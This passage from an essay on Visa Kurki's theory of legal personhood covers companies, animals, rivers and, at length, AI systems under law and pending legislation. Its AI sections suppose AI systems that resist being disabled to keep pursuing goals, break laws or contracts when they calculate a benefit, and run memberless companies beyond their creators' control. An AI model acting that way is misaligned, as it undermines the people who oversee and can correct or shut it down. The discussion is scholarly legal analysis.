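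Kurki thinks the argument from companies confuses platforms, which are sets of rights and duties, with the people or groups that hold them. If a company is just a platform, asking what else could be one is like asking who or what can be a debt. If a company is whoever holds the platform, Kurki finds that in the central cases the holder is an organised group. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such groups can be agents in their own right. For example, a board can arrive by a series of votes at a policy that none of its directors would have chosen. Such groups can also have interests distinct from their members', though only because they consist of sentient beings. Incorporation gives an existing group a legal status, much as birth gives one to a child.

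Kurki treats a company with many members as a legal person because there is a group behind it. Mary Inc. has only Mary behind it, so he treats it as a second platform for its owner, even though the two companies may formally hold exactly the same incidents.

This fits poorly with how lawyers describe companies. Suppose Mary sells half her shares to a colleague and they start running the practice together. The company's registration, contracts and debts stay the same, and a company lawyer would say that the same legal person had existed throughout. Kurki would have to say that a legal person had appeared where there was only a platform before. He can reply that the lawyer is talking about the platform, which has not changed. But then many of the entities lawyers call legal persons, including subsidiaries that exist only to hold an asset, are platforms. Kurki criticised the Orthodox View for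 conflicting with settled beliefs, but this reply requires him to reinterpret one himself.

### Animals and foetuses

The table applies Kurki's criteria to companies and to the disputed cases.

| Entity | Incidents held, or held in its name | Can it be a legal person? | Present classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with many members | Most of the nine | Yes, as a group agent | Legal person |
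| One-person company | Most of the nine | Not separately from its owner | Owner's second platform |
| Animal | Generally none, only weak protections | Yes, passively | Legal subject |
| Pet with a trust | Arguably property, with limited remedies | Yes, passively | Legal subject with some incidents |
| Foetus | Inheritance, if later born alive | Yes if sentient; disputed before that | Legal subject |
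| Whanganui River | Property, contracts, standing | No, on a secular view | Platform run for others |
| Idol | Property and standing in some systems | No, on a secular view | Platform run by its representatives |

Sentient animals can be legal persons under Kurki's test, so the open question is whether they should be. They currently hold few of the incidents of legal personhood. The main exception is the pet trust, which some American states allow. Kurki thinks the animal is arguably an owner, because lawyers typically understand such trusts as a form of ownership. The comparison with children supports him, since if a trust makes a child an owner, it is hard to deny that it makes a cat one too. But the motive for pet trusts is usually concern for people's bonds with their pets, and Kurki notes that these trusts favour animals that people happen to love.

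If animals became legal persons, lawyers would have to decide which category of person they belong to. The French scholars Caroline Regad and Cédric Riot would count them as natural persons, with different rights for companion animals, other domesticated animals and wild ones. Kurki leans towards a new category. Statutes normally use "natural person" to mean a human being, and "artificial person" fits badly because a company can replace all its owners and staff, whereas an animal remains the same individual.

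Foetuses are harder to classify. As Kurki notes, the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 left US states much freer to determine the legal status of foetuses. "Personhood amendments" would typically give the unborn certain rights, often from conception. In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki claims that foetuses already hold some rights. This is difficult to reconcile with his later requirement of sentience, at least early in pregnancy. He could say that a being that will normally become sentient already has ultimate value, but that is one of the main points in dispute over abortion, and a theory of legal personhood is unlikely to settle it.

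### Idols and the Whanganui River

The disagreement over whether idols can be legal persons is partly about what exists. If priests believe that a rock has a soul and a will, it makes sense for them to treat it as a legal person. A theorist who does not believe in souls can describe the priests' duties accurately and still deny that the rock is a legal person. Kurki says the same of the Christian God, who would be a plausible legal person if he existed.

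The 2017 act on the Whanganui River uses the name Te Awa Tupua for the river from the mountains to the sea, including its "physical and metaphysical elements", and describes it as a living whole. This reflects the Māori belief that the river is a spiritual being. Kurki accepts that anyone who shares this belief will probably find it sensible to call the river a legal person. He addresses his argument to people with a secular view of rivers.

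He contrasts two ways of using personhood to protect nature. New Zealand used direct personhood, in which lawmakers attribute the status to the river itself. The Australian state of Victoria used indirect personhood. It created a legal person called the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, which manages water entitlements for the benefit of aquatic ecosystems, and nobody had to declare that a river was a person. (Ecuador's constitution does something different again. It gives nature rights, but not the ability to own property or make contracts, so for Kurki nature there is at most a legal subject.)

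Kurki claims that direct personhood turns out to be indirect personhood once one asks who holds each position. Te Awa Tupua can own property and enter into contracts. If someone agrees to clear plastic from the river for a fee, the administrators have to pay, since the river cannot. They can also use the platform to pay compensation if a flood leads to a claim. The competences and duties therefore belong to the administrators. The claim-rights cannot belong to the river, because nobody can wrong it. They must belong to some other beneficiary, or else there is no beneficiary and the administrators carry out a purpose, as in some foundations. Either way, people run a platform to protect a river, which is what Victoria set up openly.

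Kurki thinks the administrators of Te Awa Tupua owe their duties to a collective beneficiary, made up of the sentient beings that depend on the river. But if diverting most of the water would leave all those people and animals better off but reduce the river to a trickle, administrators serving the collective would have a reason to agree, while those charged with protecting the river would have to refuse. Treating Te Awa Tupua as a foundation whose purpose is the river's health is the stronger reading, because it better fits the duty to protect the river and does not require the river to have interests.

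Dziedzic (2025), in *Legal Personhood and Agency in the Age of the Rights of Nature*, names Kurki as a leading proponent of excluding natural entities on conceptual grounds, but Kurki does not oppose the legislation. He thinks a legal person can be a useful tool for protecting a river, because the people whom pollution harms may each have too little at stake to sue. An indirect arrangement can usually provide that protection, but it may lack the symbolic value of recognising the river itself. Kurki compares this to a country that offers marriage to heterosexual couples and civil partnership to same-sex couples, with identical rights and duties. The difference in name can still be discriminatory, and it may matter to the Māori in a similar way whether parliament recognises their river or only a body that manages it.

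## How the theory classifies AI systems

AI systems are harder for Kurki to rule out as legal persons than rivers are, because a system that negotiates contracts may act in every way that matters to its business partners, even if it feels nothing. "The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences", a chapter of his first book (Kurki 2019), applies the bundle theory to AI systems. He aims only to structure the debate over whether any of them should be legal persons, and takes no side in it.

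The chapter assumes that "strong" AI systems will exist sooner or later, meaning systems that can act like a human being in the relevant respects. They need not have human-like experiences. An AI can make contracts if the other party can rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it has signed. Kurki distinguishes three contexts in which people ask about AI personhood, and different incidents matter in each:

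- In the ultimate-value context, people ask whether an AI matters for its own sake, as a child does. Protections of its existence and physical integrity are central here, though ownership and standing could also protect its autonomy.
- In the responsibility context, they ask whether an AI can itself answer for harm. The main incident is onerous legal personhood.
- In the commercial context, they ask whether an AI can buy, sell and own things. The main incidents are special rights, ownership and legal competences.

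The contexts overlap. For example, a self-driving car that had to compensate an injured cyclist would need its own money. But a legislature could let an AI trade on its own account purely for economic efficiency, without accepting that the AI matters for its own sake. Copyright is another commercial question. In 2025 a US federal appeals court held that an AI cannot hold the copyright in works it creates, because it is not an "author" under the Copyright Act (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*).

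### Robots with rights

Suppose people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots have ultimate value, they hold claim-rights under the interest theory and are therefore legal persons under the permissive version of the Orthodox View. Kurki doubts that they would be legal persons, for the same reason he doubts that cows are. The robots would be legal subjects with a few weak rights, and people could still buy and sell them. They would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and the law gave them wide-ranging protections, for example by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

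On Kurki's view, the act gives the robots rights only if they really have ultimate value. If people were wrong about the robots' pain, judges would enforce the act in the same way, but the robots would have no rights under it. Nobody can yet settle whether real AI systems have ultimate value. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The article adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

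Under a Virginia statute, a delivery robot on a pavement has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel takes this literally. Kurki reads it as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, and points out that Virginia's traffic law also gives rights to bicycles. Even on Gunkel's reading, the robots would lack nearly all the incidents of legal personhood. For example, a driver who crushed one would presumably have to compensate its owner, not the robot.

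### Separate scales for AI systems

Writers on AI and commerce often divide AI systems into tools, representatives and legal persons. Suppose an AI drafts a contract and leaves out an important clause. If the AI is a tool, like a word processor, the contract probably still binds the AI's owner, who may be able to sue the programmer. If it is a representative, the owner may not be bound by the contract, because the AI went beyond its authority. If it is a legal person, it has rights and duties of its own.

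Kurki thinks this division conflates how separate the AI's legal platform is from its owner's with how far the AI can act without supervision. For example, a teenager's savings may be separate from her father's, so that his creditors cannot take them, while he still has some control over how she spends them. The three-way division has no obvious place for an AI in her position.

In 2019, Kurki proposed two scales, separateness and independency. In the 2023 book, Kurki split independency into competences and responsibility, making three scales.

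| Scale | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | Unity: the AI has no platform of its own | Partial: the AI controls a platform, but someone can revoke the arrangement | Total: the platform is completely separate, and nobody can revoke the arrangement |
| Competences | Assimilation: the AI's transactions count as the owner's | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | Independency: the AI decides alone |
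| Responsibility | Assimilation: the AI's acts count as the owner's | Partial: the AI answers for harm in some cases | Full: the AI answers for harm in virtually all cases |

Separating the power to contract from legal responsibility is useful because a law could let an AI make contracts unsupervised and still hold its owner liable for any harm it caused. Antebellum slaves were in roughly the opposite position, since they had criminal responsibility but no power to contract.

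### Trading software and a shopping agent

Investment banks use software that trades too fast for anyone to approve each transaction. The software trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money, and the bank must honour the resulting contracts. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* therefore classifies the software as a tool, however little supervision it gets in practice, and places it at the lowest level of both 2019 scales, unity and assimilation. If the law treated the software as the bank's representative instead, the bank could sometimes escape a trade that exceeded the software's authority, and the software would move up to dependency.

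Kurki does not discuss today's personal AI agents, which can shop online through their users' connected accounts, so this paragraph applies his scales to them and does not report his own classification. Suppose a user asks such an agent for four chairs and it orders forty. The agent spends the user's money and orders in the user's name, so there is unity. If the seller can hold the user to the order, there is also assimilation of competences. If the law releases the user from the order because the agent ignored its instructions, that is dependency. A general right to return goods would not change the classification, because the user would have the same right after ordering in person. A setting that makes the agent ask before paying would not change it either, because the setting is a product feature and not a limit on a legal competence. If something goes wrong, the seller can make a claim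 against the user or perhaps the developer, but not against the agent. The agent holds none of the nine incidents and is not a legal person.

### The peculium and the company without members

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that US law might already allow an AI to control a company. A contract can make a duty depend on almost any process, such as the day's temperature or a dog's behaviour, so it can also use the output of an algorithm. The members of a limited liability company can agree to abolish its board and have the company take whatever legal actions an algorithm determines. Kurki does not vouch for this reading of US law but finds it a useful thought experiment.

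A bank could use this method to set up a trading subsidiary run by an AI. The bank would not be liable for the subsidiary's debts, but as the sole shareholder it could end the arrangement at any time, so the separation would be only partial. The AI would have dependent competences if a board could cancel large trades afterwards, and independent competences if the bank stayed out of individual trades altogether.

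Kurki compares an AI with a subsidiary to a slave in ancient Rome with a *peculium*, a fund granted by the slave's owner. The slave could use the fund to do business and make contracts. The owner owned whatever the slave acquired, was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund, and could take the fund back at will. Kurki concludes that the AI would likewise be running an extension of its owner's legal personhood. Under the Orthodox View, the AI would be a legal person, because it could decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, and would have duties distinct from the bank's.

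Bayern then considers a company with no owner. A uniform act drafted as a model for American states' laws on limited liability companies allows a company to exist for up to ninety days without members, which covers cases such as the death of a sole owner. Bayern argues that the founders can waive this limit. If so, a founder could put an AI in charge and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members that could last indefinitely. Kurki accepts that this would make the AI a legal person. He says the same of a slave who gained complete and irrevocable control of a company, though she would be a very unusual legal person, with a name like "Mary Inc." and unable to marry.

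Kurki is right that it matters whether someone can revoke the arrangement, but removing the company's members may not be enough to make it irrevocable, because somebody may still own the AI model or the computers it runs on. If a developer can switch the system off or replace it with a version that behaves differently, the AI's control of the company depends on the developer's goodwill. For the separation to be total in practice, the company would probably also need to own the system or have a firm right to keep using it.

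### How an AI could hold claim-rights

Bayern's company is a problem for Kurki's theory. A company that sells goods has a claim-right to payment, but Bayern's company has no members to hold that right, and Kurki assumes that the AI lacks the ultimate value that claim-rights normally require.

Kurki's solution starts with a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in doing their work without interference, and this interest passes to their successors with the job. If a single AI replaced the board, it could have the same kind of interest and hold claim-rights on that basis. If the foundation's rules required it to replace the AI every five years, the old system's claim-rights would pass to the new one. The foundation's purpose would still come from the people who thought the manuscript worth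 preserving.

Kurki extends this to business with the example of a property tycoon who owns land in the Blackacre District and is so unpopular that nobody there will deal with him. He sets up a company called AI Inc. to promote economic activity in the district, funds it, puts an AI in charge and gives up control by Bayern's method. If Elisabeth owes AI Inc. $5,000 under a contract, the tycoon has no claim to the money. He benefits from the company's success only as any other local landowner does. Kurki concludes that Elisabeth owes the money to AI Inc., and that the AI can hold the claim-right as the company's administrator.

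A programming error might then make the AI use the company in ways that harm its creator and everyone else. The AI would no longer serve any human purpose. Kurki thinks it would still be a legal person and hold claim-rights as long as the legal system recognised its contracts, because otherwise Elisabeth would owe the money to nobody. But he adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a "moral error", because it would be giving the protections of personhood to something that neither matters for its own sake nor serves anyone who does.

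This is hard to reconcile with Kurki's argument about rivers, since the AI would lack ultimate value and would hold claim-rights only because contracts would make little sense otherwise. Kurki points out that an idol or river has human administrators who can hold the platform, whereas AI Inc. has none. This difference does not show that the AI must be the creditor. In many legal systems, property without an owner passes to the state, and a legislature could treat Elisabeth's debt the same way. Kurki would be more consistent if he said that the law treats the runaway AI as a creditor for convenience, as he says it treats a ship as a defendant.

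### Punishment and the escape from liability

Kurki gives three reasons why building AI systems never to break the law may not work as a way to avoid punishing them. A programmer may refuse to build them that way, an AI may misunderstand the law, and breaking a legal duty is sometimes better for everyone. In his example of the third, a hotel cannot reach a family of four that has booked a room, and moves them to another hotel at a discount so that a family of twelve can stay together. The hotel has breached its contract, but everyone is better off, and the creator of an AI might want it to act the same way.

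The case for punishing AI systems is that punishment can deter them. Suppose a trading AI aims only to make as much money as possible. It will engage in insider trading if the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, so a larger fine can deter it even if it feels no fear or guilt. Fines work only if the AI owns property, but an AI with any goal has a reason to avoid being disabled, because that would stop it from achieving the goal. Kurki also mentions reprogramming, destruction and a kind of forced labour, in which the authorities use the system for their own purposes.

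The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon, so there may be no one to hold responsible when one kills civilians. Kurki accepts that an AI might not morally deserve punishment, but thinks deterrence can still justify punishing it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) develops the same idea, citing the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. A judge might also cut off a lawbreaking system's access to computing power. But the article concedes that much more work is needed to find out whether legal incentives would influence an AI's behaviour. Copying makes deterrence more doubtful, because disabling one copy does little to deter a system if other copies can pursue the same goal.

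The main objection is that AI personhood would let humans escape liability, much as companies can shield their owners. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a 2026 report on the state bills, replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. Kurki likewise thinks programmers and owners could remain liable for AI systems they build to commit crimes.

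Kurki's scales help to show when AI personhood would let people escape responsibility. A partially responsible AI can be answerable alongside its makers, but a fully responsible one almost always answers in their place. The objection to personhood is then strong, especially if the AI has no money to pay its victims. But a company can limit its losses even when the AI is not a legal person, as the bank in Kurki's example does by moving the AI into a separate subsidiary. A ban on AI personhood would not prevent this. A law that makes parent companies pay when they deliberately underfund such subsidiaries would do more to address it.

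### Laws and bills on AI personhood

AI Frontiers counts four American states that had banned AI personhood by September 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Only Idaho's and Utah's laws clearly prohibit it. Liebman reports that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it in 2023, and left a general definition of "person". According to FastDemocracy's summary, Tennessee's law of April 2026 clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. Courts use definitions like these to interpret statutes, but the definitions would not obviously prevent a later statute from giving AI systems a particular right by name.

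Neither prohibition specifies which incidents it bars. Idaho's 2022 law provides only that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and defines it as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. Liebman considers three readings in light of the Bundle Theory:

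- The laws might bar every incident. But both also cover animals, which already have some legal protection in both states, and in Utah pets can benefit from trusts.
- They might bar only the complete set. That would prohibit very little, since children are legal persons without the complete set.
- They might bar whatever number is enough for personhood. Nobody knows what that number is.

A Robot Welfare Act would conflict with Utah's law on the first reading, but not on the second and probably not on the third. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not to property, and whether a city could tax an AI, questions the laws do not settle.

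The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the 2025–26 session, is much more specific. It would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property, bearing liability, or serving as company directors or managers. Claimants could recover damages from a parent company that had intentionally underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying. The ban on company roles would probably also block Bayern's method. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws do not address whether non-persons can run companies, so a state could prohibit AI personhood and still allow the arrangement that Kurki thinks would create it.

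The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law. Courts would have to apply that rule, but on Kurki's view it could not settle whether anyone can wrong an AI. The Regulatory Review suggests that such laws should expire after, for example, ten years unless renewed, so that legislators have to consider new evidence.

Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run without shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The Senate was still debating the plan in August, according to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026). The most autonomous version resembles Bayern's company, but a human representative would have to carry out any act that needs a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability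 for the company's obligations at formation. On Kurki's scales, such a company would probably have a high degree of separateness, partly dependent competences and partial responsibility.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would leave no clearly accountable human behind a company's decisions. President Javier Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a company with its own assets gives victims something to claim against. He added that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, as Harari had suggested, an AI would have a strong reason to obey the law. The first point holds only if the company has enough money to pay. The second assumes that the AI aims to keep the company going, but an AI with some other goal might accept bankruptcy to achieve it.
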